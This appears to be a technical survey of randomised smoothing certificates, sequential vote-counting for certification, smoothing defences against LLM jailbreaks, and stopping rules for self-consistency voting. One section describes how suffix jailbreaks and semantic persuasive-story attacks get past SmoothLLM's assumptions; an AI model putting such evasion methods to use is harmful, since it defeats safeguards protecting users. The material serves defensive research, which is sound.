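Adaptive attacks get past detectors because a detector's error bounds don't limit how far an attacker can move a vote share. Under randomised smoothing with normally distributed noise, a small change to an image can lower a label's vote share by at most a calculable amount, so a label with a large enough majority is certain to keep it.

### From a vote share to a radius

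To label an image by smoothing, a defender adds an independent, normally distributed random number with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs the network on many such noisy copies and returns the most common label. Cao and Gong had proposed a similar vote without proving anything about it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, improved on two earlier proofs and found the exact guarantee. If the top label's vote share *p* is above one half, that label also has the largest vote share at every image whose Euclidean distance from the original is less than

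$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal random number falls below with probability *p*, and *R* is the certified radius.

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and "cat" has a vote share of 0.9. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the radius is 0.64. An attacker could change a single colour value by 0.64, or each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by almost 3 of the 255 brightness steps, and "cat" would still win the vote.

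The proof looks for the network that would be worst for the defender. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and when an attacker moves the image by a distance *d*, the cloud moves with it. The defender knows only that a share *p* of the original cloud gets the label "cat". The worst network gives that label to exactly the points that lose the most probability when the cloud moves. Neyman and Pearson's argument about likelihood ratios identifies these points, and for normal noise they lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move. With that network, the vote share of "cat" falls to

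$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as *d* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*). In the example, a change of length 0.3 could reduce the share from 0.9 to 0.75 at worst. Because the worst network is a possible one, no larger radius follows from the vote share alone.

### Why certification takes 100,000 votes

The defender can't observe *p* directly and has to estimate it from votes. Cohen and colleagues use 100 votes to choose the label, then 100,000 fresh votes to estimate its share. From the fresh votes they calculate a lower bound that exceeds the true share at most 0.1% of the time, and they use this bound in the formula in place of *p*. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. On one GPU, this took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. At that rate, 50,000 ImageNet images would take about two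 months.

Certifying a large radius takes many votes, even when they are unanimous. After *n* unanimous votes at an error limit of α, the lower bound on the winning label's probability is α^(1/*n*). With α at 0.001, 1,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most 2.46σ, and 100,000 certify at most 3.81σ. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) derives how much smaller the certified radius is with about 1,000 votes than with an unlimited number.

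### Certification as a yes-or-no test

A defender often wants to know only whether an image is safe up to some chosen radius *r*. By the formula, it is safe if the vote share is above Φ(*r*/σ), which the defender can calculate beforehand. When σ is 1, a radius of 0.5 requires a vote share above 0.691, and a radius of 2 requires one above 0.977. Certification then means deciding whether a vote share is above or below a known value, which is the kind of problem the SPRT was designed for.

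Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that using 100,000 votes limits wrong certificates to 0.1%, as intended, but usually makes wrong refusals far rarer than necessary. If the vote share is 0.5 and the required value is 0.4, then 1,000 votes already give the wrong answer only about twice in a billion.

If the defender knew the true vote share, an SPRT comparing it with the required share would need the fewest votes on average. The defender doesn't know it, and a poor guess can greatly increase the number of votes needed. Suppose an image has a vote share of 0.99, the required share is 0.691, and certification requires a likelihood ratio of 1,000. An SPRT with 0.99 as its second hypothesis takes about 22 votes, while one with a cautious second hypothesis of 0.71 takes about 270.

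### Betting against a vote share

Voráček's solution replaces the fixed second hypothesis with a bettor who learns. To test whether the vote share equals some value *p*, the bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it on every vote, a fraction *b* on the label and the rest against it. A vote for the label pays 1/*p* times the money staked on it. Any other vote pays 1/(1−*p*) times the money staked against it. If the share really is *p*, the game is fair, because the average wealth after a vote is

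$$p\cdot\frac{b}{p}+(1-p)\cdot\frac{1-b}{1-p}=1$$

times the wealth before it, whatever the bettor stakes. If the share is something else, a skilful bettor can grow rich, so a large fortune is evidence against *p*. After *t* votes, the wealth is

$$W_t(p)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(\frac{b_i}{p}\right)^{x_i}\left(\frac{1-b_i}{1-p}\right)^{1-x_i},$$

where *b*ᵢ is the fraction staked on the label before vote *i*, and *x*ᵢ is 1 if that vote goes to the label and 0 if not.

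A bettor who knew the true share *q* would stake *q* on the label every time, since this makes the logarithm of the wealth grow fastest on average. The wealth is then the likelihood ratio for *q* against *p*, so this bettor is running an SPRT.

Voráček's bettor uses the votes so far to estimate the probability that a vote is for the label. After *H* votes for the label out of *t*, it stakes a fraction (*H* + ½)/(*t* + 1) of its money on the next vote being for the label. If it used the plain average *H*/*t*, which is 0 or 1 after a single vote, it would stake everything on one outcome and go bankrupt at the first vote the other way.

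Ville's inequality applies to this wealth as it does to an SPRT's likelihood ratio, so the probability of ever reaching *a* units in a fair game is at most 1/*a*. Suppose the bettor quits on reaching *a*. If the probability of this were above 1/*a*, the bettor's average final wealth would exceed *a* × 1/*a* = 1, which is impossible in a fair game. A defender who rejects *p* when the wealth reaches 1,000 therefore rejects a true value at most 0.1% of the time, however long the voting lasts.

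Suppose every vote goes to the label and the required share is 0.691. The first stake is one half, which is too low for these payouts, so the wealth drops to 0.72. It is back above 1 after the fourth vote and passes 1,000 at the 25th. A bettor who knew from the start that the votes would be unanimous would need 19 votes to pass 1,000, six fewer than one who has to learn this from the votes. If the required share is 0.977, the bettor who has to learn needs about 460 votes and the one who knew needs 301.

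The stakes depend only on the votes, so the defender can use the same votes to play against every possible value of *p* at once. The values not yet rejected form an interval that shrinks as votes come in, and the series of intervals is called a confidence sequence. The game against the true share is fair, so there is at least a 99.9% chance that every interval contains that share. The defender certifies the image once the whole interval is above Φ(*r*/σ) and refuses once the whole interval is below it.

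With a confidence sequence, a defender can also stop at any point, including at a cap, and use the current lower bound, which still gives a valid certificate for a smaller radius. SATYA's cap, in contrast, raises its error rate far above the stated limit.

### Checking at doubling sample sizes

Voráček also gives a simpler construction, which needs only ordinary confidence intervals. The defender calculates an interval after 2, 4, 8, 16 votes and so on, and divides the error budget among these checks. Check number *k* gets

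$$\alpha_k=\frac{\alpha}{k(k+1)}.$$

These amounts never add up to more than α, however many checks there are. Since 1/(*k*(*k*+1)) equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k*+1), most of the terms cancel, and the first *n* amounts add up to α(1 − 1/(*n*+1)).

The error budget lasts because the checks become infrequent. The tenth check comes after 1,024 votes and still gets 1/110 of the budget. The error limit affects an interval's width only through the square root of a logarithm, so this interval is only about 30% wider than one that uses the whole budget. A defender who checked after every vote would have to spread the budget over 1,024 checks by then.

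As the number of votes grows, the intervals from doubling shrink at the best possible rate, while those from betting are eventually slightly wider. Betting usually performs better at practical sample sizes, partly because it can stop at any vote. In his experiments, Voráček reduced the delay between checks by increasing the sample by 10% each time instead of doubling it.

### How many votes this saves

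*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) had already reduced the computation by taking votes in stages. The method starts with 100 votes. It certifies the image if the lower bound is high enough, and stops without a certificate if an upper bound shows that success is unlikely. Otherwise it moves on to 1,000 fresh votes, then 10,000, then 120,000. An image still undecided after the last stage gets no certificate. The error budget for wrong certificates is divided equally among the four stages.

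In one CIFAR-10 experiment with a radius equal to σ, the first stage settled 75.4% of the images and only 3% reached the last. The method used about a twentieth of the usual votes. About four-fifths of those votes went to that 3%, because the step from 10,000 to 120,000 votes is so large. For a radius of 3σ, the method used about a sixth of the usual votes. That radius requires a share of 0.9987, which even 1,000 unanimous votes can't establish, so the first two stages can only rule images out.

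Voráček compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with σ at 1 and an error limit of 0.001. He then repeated the comparison after retraining the network. These are the average votes per image:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 | Retrained: 0.5 | Retrained: 1.25 | Retrained: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages (Horváth and colleagues) | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 | 4,150 | 2,266 | 4,760 |
| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 | 2,206 | 1,665 | 3,932 |
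| Growing samples, divided budget | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 | 2,665 | 1,674 | 3,717 |

Both of Voráček's methods needed fewer votes than the stages in every case, but the size of the reduction varied a lot. The stages needed 3.7 times as many votes as betting at a radius of 0.5 with the first network, but only 1.2 times as many at a radius of 2 with the second. Retraining alone changed the average number of votes that betting needed at a radius of 0.5 by a factor of four, probably because a few images with vote shares close to the required value dominate the average. An image with unanimous votes needs only 25 at that radius, far below either average.

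Betting reduced the running time by a smaller proportion than it reduced the number of votes. At a radius of 0.5, it took 0.05 seconds per image, compared with 0.13 seconds for the staged method. Voráček kept the hardware busy by filling each batch of 100 runs with copies of several undecided images.

Taking more votes makes the estimate of the true share more precise, but a better classifier raises the share itself. Horváth and colleagues calculated for one example that averaging the scores of 50 networks would increase the expected radius by 191%. Taking 50 times as many votes from a single network, which requires the same amount of computation, would increase it by 28%.

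### Budgets for measuring the radius

Some defenders want the largest radius they can certify for each image, which takes more votes than a yes-or-no answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, choose the number of votes separately for each image. Their method takes a pilot sample of 1,000 votes to estimate a range for the vote share. It then looks up how many votes would bring the radius within, say, 0.05 of what 100,000 votes would certify. (This is a different group from the designers of graph-guided testing.)

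On 500 ImageNet images with σ at 1, this reduced the time from 962 to 250 minutes. The average certified radius was 0.958, compared with 0.917 when every image got the same number of votes and the total computation was the same. The largest loss on any image was 0.05 instead of 0.35.

The method uses the most votes on images whose votes are nearly unanimous, the opposite of what an SPRT does. This is because, in the radius formula, a tiny increase in the lower bound adds a lot of radius when the share is near 1. An image with a share near one half has a radius of almost zero, so using fewer votes can't reduce it much.

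Voráček describes the limit on the loss as heuristic because it treats the measured share as if it were the true one. The printed algorithm also includes the pilot votes in the final estimate, although they helped to decide the sample size. The standard bound assumes a size fixed in advance, so its 0.1% limit no longer holds exactly. The effect is probably small, because the pilot made up only about 4% of the votes. A confidence sequence avoids both problems, since the defender can stop when the interval is narrow enough. But in Voráček's test, narrowing the interval to a width of 0.01 took almost 200,000 votes on average.

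### What the guarantee covers

A certificate holds against every change shorter than the radius, even if the attacker knows the network, the noise level and the whole procedure. It doesn't depend on which attacks the defender has seen or on how clean and attacked images differ, and Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about the network. The certificate can be wrong only because of the random noise the defender draws, and the defender chooses the maximum probability of that error. No detector based on label changes has a guarantee like this.

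The certified radii are small, though. On ImageNet, a change of length 1 can alter ten pixels by 80 brightness steps each or 1,000 pixels by 8, but spread over the whole image, it is less than one step per colour value. The guarantee also applies only to changes of small Euclidean length, so it may not cover an adversarial patch or a slight rotation, which can look harmless and still be much longer than any certified radius.

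Larger radii need more noise, and more noise costs accuracy. Cohen and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks on noisy images and chose the best σ for each radius:

| Radius | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified at this radius | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

A certified label can also be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the label is stable. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier failed to give the right label to about a third of the images before any attack, and some of the wrong labels may well have had large radii. Researchers can leave these out of a table because they know the true labels, but a defender in practice can't tell which labels are wrong.

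A certificate describes only the surroundings of the image the defender received, so it doesn't show whether someone had already tampered with that image. If the received image has a certified radius of 0.64, the original would have got the same label provided the attacker's change was shorter than 0.64. A longer change might have moved the image into the middle of a region where the classifier gives the wrong label, and that label would then be certified.

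The guarantee also concerns true vote shares, while a working system labels images from a limited number of votes. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay inside the radius and still lower the top label's share to just above one half. The label is still correct in principle, but the system will usually abstain. This is similar to forcing an SPRT into a long run. With 100 votes per image and no attack, their ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 votes, it abstained on 1%.

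In other respects the certificates are too cautious. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, note that certified robustness remains well below what researchers measure with actual attacks. Part of the gap arises because the simple formula treats all the other labels as if they were a single label. If the top label has a share of 0.45 and the runner-up 0.2, this formula certifies nothing, but one that uses both shares gives a radius of 0.36σ.

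In one of Voráček's experiments, dividing the error budget between two labels raised the average radius from 0.50 to 0.61. Delattre and colleagues object that two shares are too few because the votes determine which label is the runner-up. They give a counterexample and a method that keeps the error within its limit by grouping the unlikely labels. The dispute doesn't affect the vote counts for fixed radii, which involve only the top label.

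### Faster certificates in 2025 and 2026

In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) try to avoid most of the votes by training a second network to predict the vote shares from a single run on the clean image. They compare its predictions with real votes on a set of calibration images and choose a safety margin that covers most of its overestimates. If the margin is 0.05 and the network predicts a share of 0.90, the radius is calculated from 0.85.

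On CIFAR-10, this method certified the correct label for 70.3% of images, compared with 70.9% when using 10,000 votes per image. Preparing the second network takes so much computation that the method reduces total computation only after 50,000 to 100,000 images, or about 200,000 if the alternative is a method that stops early.

This guarantee is much weaker than the usual one. The main comparison allowed both methods an error rate of 25% rather than 0.1%, although Park and colleagues also tested their method at limits down to 1%. More importantly, the limit applies only to the average error rate over images that resemble the calibration set. An attacker can look for images on which the second network overestimates the share, and the guarantee does not cover those.

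Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace the noisy runs with a calculation. They approximate most of the network by a linear function near the image, calculate how noise would spread through it, and draw simulated votes from the result. The method was up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. Lin and colleagues argue that the certificates remain valid, but the simulated votes depend on the approximation. With σ at 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 14, and a linear approximation of a neural network may be inaccurate that far from the image.

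Accepting smaller radii is simpler. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses 200 votes per input to certify a language model that detects attacks in network traffic. Measured robustness was up to 30 percentage points above the certified level, which the paper presents as evidence that so few votes give a cautious bound. Some of the difference must have other causes, because the attacks were prepared on a different model and the measured figure excluded inputs that the classifier already misclassified.

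Each vote takes more compute when the model is large. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which applies smoothing to models that take both images and text, reports that certification still usually requires tens or hundreds of thousands of runs.

### Voting over altered prompts

Gaussian noise doesn't suit text, but other random changes can replace it. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes random parts of a text and certifies the label against a limited number of edits.

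Other defences use voting against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model answer a request it should refuse. The best known is SmoothLLM, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes. SmoothLLM makes a fixed number of copies of the prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each, and collects the model's answer to every copy. A separate classifier labels each answer as jailbroken or not, and SmoothLLM returns one of the answers whose label matches the majority. This works against attacks that append a string of odd characters, because such strings often stop working after a few random changes.

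Its certificate depends on that fragility. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) explains that the proof assumes the attack fails whenever at least *k* characters of the added string change. Cohen and colleagues' proof makes no such assumption about the attacker. Semantic attacks rely on the meaning of the prompt, such as a persuasive story, which still makes sense with a few spelling mistakes. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) notes that these attacks are built to fall outside the *k*-character condition.

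Later defences change the prompt's wording or its representation inside the model instead of its characters. Semantic smoothing, also covered in *Breaking the Assumptions*, takes a vote over paraphrases and summaries of the prompt. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the numbers that represent the words inside the model, and takes a majority vote on each of the first few words of the answer.

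*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses how the chance of a refusal depends on the number of copies. If each copy independently leads to a refusal 70% of the time, a majority vote over three copies gives a refusal 78% of the time, and a vote over nine gives one 90% of the time. Adding copies makes the defence worse if each copy leads to a refusal less than half the time.

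Every vote here requires a complete answer from a language model, so stopping early saves computation. The simplest way is to stop a vote of nine once five answers agree, which never changes the result. With a refusal rate of 70% per copy, this takes 6.9 answers on average. At the same refusal rate, an SPRT that stops when one side leads by three does slightly better, deciding correctly 93% of the time with an average of 6.4 answers. It averages only 3.3 answers if 95% of the copies lead to a refusal, and nine if half do. These figures assume that the classifier judging the answers makes no mistakes. An answer that fools the classifier gives a wrong vote, and stopping early does not correct it.

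## Choosing among many answers from a language model

The jailbreak defences give every answer one of two labels. But a language model asked the same maths question many times can give dozens of different answers, and the most common one may get far less than half the votes.

Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, runs a language model many times on the same question and returns the most common final answer. The question doesn't need to change between runs because the model picks each word partly at random and so reasons differently each time. Each run's final answer is one vote, and an answer's vote share is the probability that a run ends with it. Users often collect 40 or 64 votes per question, each with its own written chain of reasoning.

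### The most common answer may have no majority

An answer has an absolute majority if its vote share is above one half. It is the unique most common answer, or mode, if its share is larger than every other answer's. With only two possible answers, these mean the same thing. But if four answers have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the first is the mode but has no majority. The SPRT from the "cat" and "dog" example would usually conclude, correctly, that the first answer's share is 0.4 rather than 0.6, but this doesn't show which answer is the most common.

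Real votes can be much more scattered. *CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a geometry problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, that took OpenAI's o3-mini model 63 votes. The correct answer, 127, got nine of them. Three wrong answers got six each, and 17 other answers got between one and five each.

### Testing several hypotheses at once

Carl Baum and Venugopal Veeravalli extended the SPRT to more than two hypotheses in 1994. Their test gives each hypothesis a starting probability, updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after every observation, and stops when one reaches a threshold, such as 95%. If one of the hypotheses is true and all start out equally probable, the chance of a wrong choice, averaged over the hypotheses, is then at most 5%. With two hypotheses, the test is an ordinary SPRT.

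Suppose a question has four possible answers, and each hypothesis gives one of them a share of 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each. A vote for an answer then doubles the probability of its hypothesis relative to each of the others. If answer *i* has *n*ᵢ votes, the probability of its hypothesis is

$$\frac{2^{n_i}}{2^{n_1}+2^{n_2}+2^{n_3}+2^{n_4}}.$$

This passes 95% when the answer is six votes ahead of each of its three rivals, or five ahead of one and seven ahead of the other two. Against a single rival, a lead of five is enough, so the additional rivals add little to the required lead.

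The hypotheses are harder to supply because the user has to list every possible answer and state its share under each hypothesis. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, and the shares differ from question to question. If the real shares match none of the hypotheses, the error limit no longer applies.

### A contest between the two leaders

A simpler approach is to compare two answers at a time and ignore votes for the others, so the user doesn't need to know anything about those other answers. If the two have shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first gets a fraction *p*₁/(*p*₁+*p*₂) of the votes for either, and it is the more common of the two exactly when this fraction is above one half. For example, shares of 0.4 and 0.3 give a fraction of 0.571.

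To show that an answer is the most common, the user can test it against every rival without dividing the error limit among the tests. If the answer is not the unique most common one, some particular rival is at least as common. A false result would require the answer to pass the test against that rival, which the full error limit already makes unlikely. In practice, the user can check only the runner-up, since an answer that is far enough ahead of the runner-up is also far enough ahead of the rest.

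Choosing the leading answer and testing it on the same votes can raise the risk of a false result. Suppose ten answers are equally common. If the user names one before the voting starts, only a lucky run for that answer can produce a false result. If the user tests whichever answer is ahead, a lucky run for any of the ten can produce one, and the risk can be up to ten times as large. One remedy is to divide the error limit among the answers that might lead. If their number is unknown, the first answer to take the lead can get half of the limit, the second a sixth and so on, as Voráček divides it among checks. Another remedy is to pick a candidate from a first batch of votes and test it on fresh ones, as Cohen and colleagues do for smoothing.

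*PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences* (2021) compares one-against-one contests between answers with estimating each answer's share against all the rest. With many popular confidence bounds, the one-against-one contests never stop later than the other method. One version also needs the fewest possible votes on average as the error limit approaches zero.

Close contests still take many votes. For shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, an SPRT that knew the top two shares but not which answer had which would need about 100 votes on average at 5% error limits. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum for a rule that has to work for any shares. With a small error limit δ, it is about 140 × ln(1/δ) votes, or roughly 640 at a limit of 1%. When the limit is very small, this minimum is four times what the SPRT needs, because the SPRT only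 has to tell a 4-to-3 lead from a 3-to-4 deficit, while the general rule has to tell the lead from a tie, which is half as far away.

### ConSol and its lead of three

ConSol, a method by Lee and colleagues, applies the SPRT to the two most common answers. It tests the hypothesis that they are equally common against the hypothesis that the leader gets 0.5001 of their combined votes. Lee and colleagues chose such close hypotheses so that the test would detect small differences. They set β, the limit on the probability of missing a real leader, at 0.949976. They reasoned that when no answer dominates, the most common one is usually wrong, so giving up early loses little. Each run uses at most 256 votes.

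The choice of β implies an α of 5%, which makes the upper threshold (1 − 0.949976)/0.05, or 1.00048. Each vote for the leader multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.0002, and each vote for the runner-up almost exactly cancels one for the leader. The ratio therefore crosses the upper threshold when the leader is three votes ahead. Reaching the lower threshold would take more than 1,200 votes, even in a permanent tie. ConSol's test thus amounts to stopping at a lead of three votes, and it never gives up early, although the high β was meant to allow that.

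With these settings, Lee and colleagues' method doesn't control the chance of declaring a leader when there is none, although they say it does so carefully. Wald's exact bound on that error is α/(1−β), which here is 99.95%. If each vote were equally likely to go to either of two answers, one would lead by three after nine votes on average, and the test would nearly always declare it dominant.

The rule still did well in their experiments. They compared it with 40 votes per question and with Adaptive-Consistency, an earlier stopping rule with a cap of 40. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems:

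| Questions and model | Correct: 40 votes | Correct: Adaptive-Consistency | Correct: ConSol | Text saved: Adaptive-Consistency | Text saved: ConSol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, o3-mini, low effort | 70.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 47.9% | 63.9% |
| AIME 2024, o3-mini, medium effort | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 62.8% | 84.8% |
| AIME 2024, o3-mini, high effort | 96.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 64.6% | 84.5% |
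| GPQA Diamond, o3-mini, low effort | 68.2% | 67.2% | 66.7% | 70.1% | 86.2% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini | 94.2% | 94.2% | 93.5% | 82.8% | 88.6% |

The savings are close to the limit, because a rule that takes at least three votes can't save more than about 92.5% of the text that 40 votes require. The jump from 70% to 80% in the first row is a difference of only three problems out of 30. Lee and colleagues think it comes from the higher cap, which lets the test take more votes on hard problems, but a difference that small could also be luck.

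Stopping at a three-vote lead works because most questions aren't close. If the leader gets 90% of the votes for the top two answers, the gambler's-ruin formula gives an error rate of 0.14%. If it gets 60%, the error rate is 23%. In Lee and colleagues' data, the most common answer usually had more than half of all votes, especially with stronger models.

ConSol also saves time by requesting votes in small batches. Each batch contains the smallest number of further votes that could end the test, typically two or three.

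### Voting on a million steps

A lead of three was also enough for a much more demanding task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, all of which must be correct. The researchers gave the model the strategy and asked for one move at a time. For each move, they collected answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other.

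If the correct move always has a vote share *p* above one half and all wrong votes go to a single rival, which is the worst case, the gambler's-ruin formula from the "cat" and "dog" test applies to each move. The probability of completing all *s* moves without an error is then

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

Suppose the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong. Without voting, it would make about 1,050 mistakes. Requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of a perfect solution. Requiring a lead of three raises that to 99.9%, because each move then has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, and it takes just over three votes per move on average. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly larger leads.

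Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model, with *k* = 3, and it made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most moves needed only the first three votes, but one took 18 rounds.

ConSol's settings amount to this same stopping rule. Its error rate is about one in a billion here, but would be 23% if the vote shares were 60% and 40%. Only the vote shares account for the difference, so a user who doesn't know them can't work out the error rate from the size of the lead.

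### Bayesian rules

Adaptive-Consistency, from *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023), also compares the two leading answers, but it treats the top answer's share of their combined votes as unknown. It starts with every share from 0 to 1 equally plausible, updates this belief after each vote, and stops when the probability that the top answer is really ahead exceeds 95%. Four unanimous votes are enough, bringing the probability to 97%. If the runner-up gets one vote, the top answer needs six.

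If the fractions on real questions were spread as evenly as the rule assumes, a 95% probability would be right 95% of the time, no matter how often the user checked. The rule doesn't guarantee this accuracy for an individual question. If two answers are equally common, four votes in a row will be identical one time in eight, and the rule would then declare a leader. Lee and colleagues criticise the rule for this weakness, although their own settings share it and are worse.

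Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025), in *CGES*, add the model's confidence in each answer, which they calculate mostly from the probabilities it gave to the words it wrote. CGES (confidence-guided early stopping) works like Baum and Veeravalli's test, with the confidence *C* in place of a fixed share. If there are *K* possible answers, a vote multiplies the score of its answer, relative to every other, by

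$$\frac{C\,(K-1)}{1-C}.$$

With four answers, a vote at a confidence of 0.4 doubles the relative score, as in the earlier example, while a vote at 0.9 multiplies it by 27. One vote at 0.9 therefore counts for almost five at 0.4, so a confident minority can win. In one of Aghazadeh and colleagues' examples, majority voting chose the wrong answer, 28, and CGES chose the correct one, 29.

Aghazadeh and colleagues compared CGES with 16 votes per question on five sets of questions. CGES needed 6.7 votes on average and stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the accuracy of full voting. Adaptive-Consistency, which only counts answers, needed 8.6 votes for almost the same accuracy, so using confidence scores saved about two more votes. The comparison slightly favours CGES because they chose its stopping threshold for each set based on accuracy on that same set. On GPQA, where the confidence scores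 barely differed between right and wrong answers, CGES used 12.4 votes and lost two percentage points of accuracy.

CGES limits how often the answer itself is wrong. If it stops at a probability of 95%, the answer is wrong at most 5% of the time. This holds only if each confidence score is the exact probability that the correct answer comes up, and wrong votes are spread evenly over the other answers. Real confidence scores don't meet this requirement. Aghazadeh and colleagues prove that even with imperfect scores, CGES eventually finds the correct answer if the scores favour it strongly enough on average. If they favour a wrong answer instead, more votes raise the probability that CGES assigns to that answer.

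### Certificates for the most common answer

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 give firm limits for any vote shares, using the same kind of bet against a hypothesis as Voráček's confidence sequences. Paula Cordero-Encinar and Andrew Duncan published the first, the Martingale Majority Certificate, in 2025. It follows the leading answer and limits the probability of issuing a false certificate, whenever the user stops. Huang and colleagues describe it as certifying an absolute majority, so it is unsuitable for scattered votes. An answer with a share of 0.4 should almost never get a certificate, no matter how many votes the user collects or how far behind the other answers are.

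CITE, by Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), certifies the unique most common answer instead, and the user doesn't need a list of the possible answers. This creates a new risk, since the real winner might be an answer that hasn't come up yet. CITE therefore issues a certificate only when two conditions hold at the same time:

- The chosen answer is far enough ahead of the runner-up. A bettor's wealth measures this, growing by a fixed percentage with each vote for the chosen answer and shrinking by the same percentage with each vote for the runner-up. CITE averages over several such percentages, because the best one depends on the unknown shares.
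- A lower bound on the share of the chosen answer is above an upper bound on the share of any unseen answer. At an error limit of 5%, an unseen answer could still have a share of 35% after 12 votes, but less than 7% after 100.

In a simulation with vote shares resembling a language model's, CITE certified the right answer within 512 votes in 93% of runs, after 234 votes on average. The majority certificate succeeded in at most 0.2% of runs, even with 2,048 votes. The two methods differed little on emergency-room cases, where each model usually gave the same answer every time. With one model, CITE certified at least 98% of those cases after about 12 votes on average. Ota and colleagues also tested the 5% error limit by running CITE and the competing methods with the runner-up as the answer to certify, so that any certificate was an error. The highest rate of false certificates for any method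 on any problem was 5.2%, which is within the experiment's noise.

CITE's limit applies only if the user names the answer before the voting. Ota and colleagues do not settle whether the method would stay as fast if it were corrected to allow certifying whichever answer is currently leading. For now, a user can choose the answer from a separate first batch of votes, which adds to the number of votes needed.

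Huang and colleagues reduce the number of runs by using the probabilities that a model assigns to every option in a multiple-choice question after a chain of reasoning, before it picks one. Their method, ASC-D, bets on the differences between these probabilities and keeps the chance of returning anything but the most common answer within a chosen limit. For answer shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the minimum number of runs falls from about 140 × ln(1/δ) to between 10 and 140 times ln(1/δ), depending on how much the probabilities vary from run to run. On a set of multiple-choice questions, ASC-D needed 46% to 96% fewer runs than rules that count answers, with the largest reductions where the leading answers had the closest shares. ASC-D requires access to the model's probabilities and a fixed list of options.

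Some questions are too close to settle with any practical number of votes. BARS, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), works within a fixed budget and either answers early, answers after using the whole budget, or refuses to answer. It refuses when it can't establish that the budget is large enough, and the user might then ask a person or a stronger model.

One version of BARS has proven limits, but it requires knowing the maximum number of different answers. This version limits the probability that the rule answers a question and gets it wrong. Refusals don't count as wrong, so under a 5% limit, a rule that answers only half the questions can be wrong on 10% of those it answers. The limit on unnecessary refusals also contains a term that users can only estimate from data.

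Liu and colleagues found that the version with proven guarantees could not work at a realistic budget, so their experiments with a language model used a version without them. On GSM8K, this version took 22.3% fewer votes than a fixed eight per question but left 18.8% of the questions unanswered. On MATH, a harder set, it was right on 82.5% of the questions it answered but left about half of the difficult questions unanswered. Much of that accuracy probably comes from leaving out questions the model would have got wrong.

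### When independent votes share a mistake

All these limits require the votes on a question to be independent, as with votes on altered images, so a run that ends in "127" must not make the next run more likely to end in "127". The votes can be independent whether or not the model tends to make the same mistake every time.

Suppose a model solving Meyerson and colleagues' puzzle always gets the same one move in 1,000 wrong and never errs on the rest. Its average error rate is one in 1,000, but voting would not correct any of its mistakes. A simple check for this problem is to count the moves on which the first two votes are both wrong. If every move had the same small error rate, the researchers should have found one or two such moves at most. They found many more when they accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. They reduced the number by discarding such answers before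 the vote, since excessive length and bad formatting are both signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

The runs can also be dependent. If several continue from the same opening passage of reasoning, that passage will tend to make their answers agree. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) points out that existing certificates all assume independent runs, and it separates two claims that a user might confuse. The first is that the model favours the answer given the reasoning drawn for this prompt, and the second is that it favours the answer on average over its own randomness. A thousand runs that share an opening may give strong evidence for the first claim but little more evidence for the second than a single run would.

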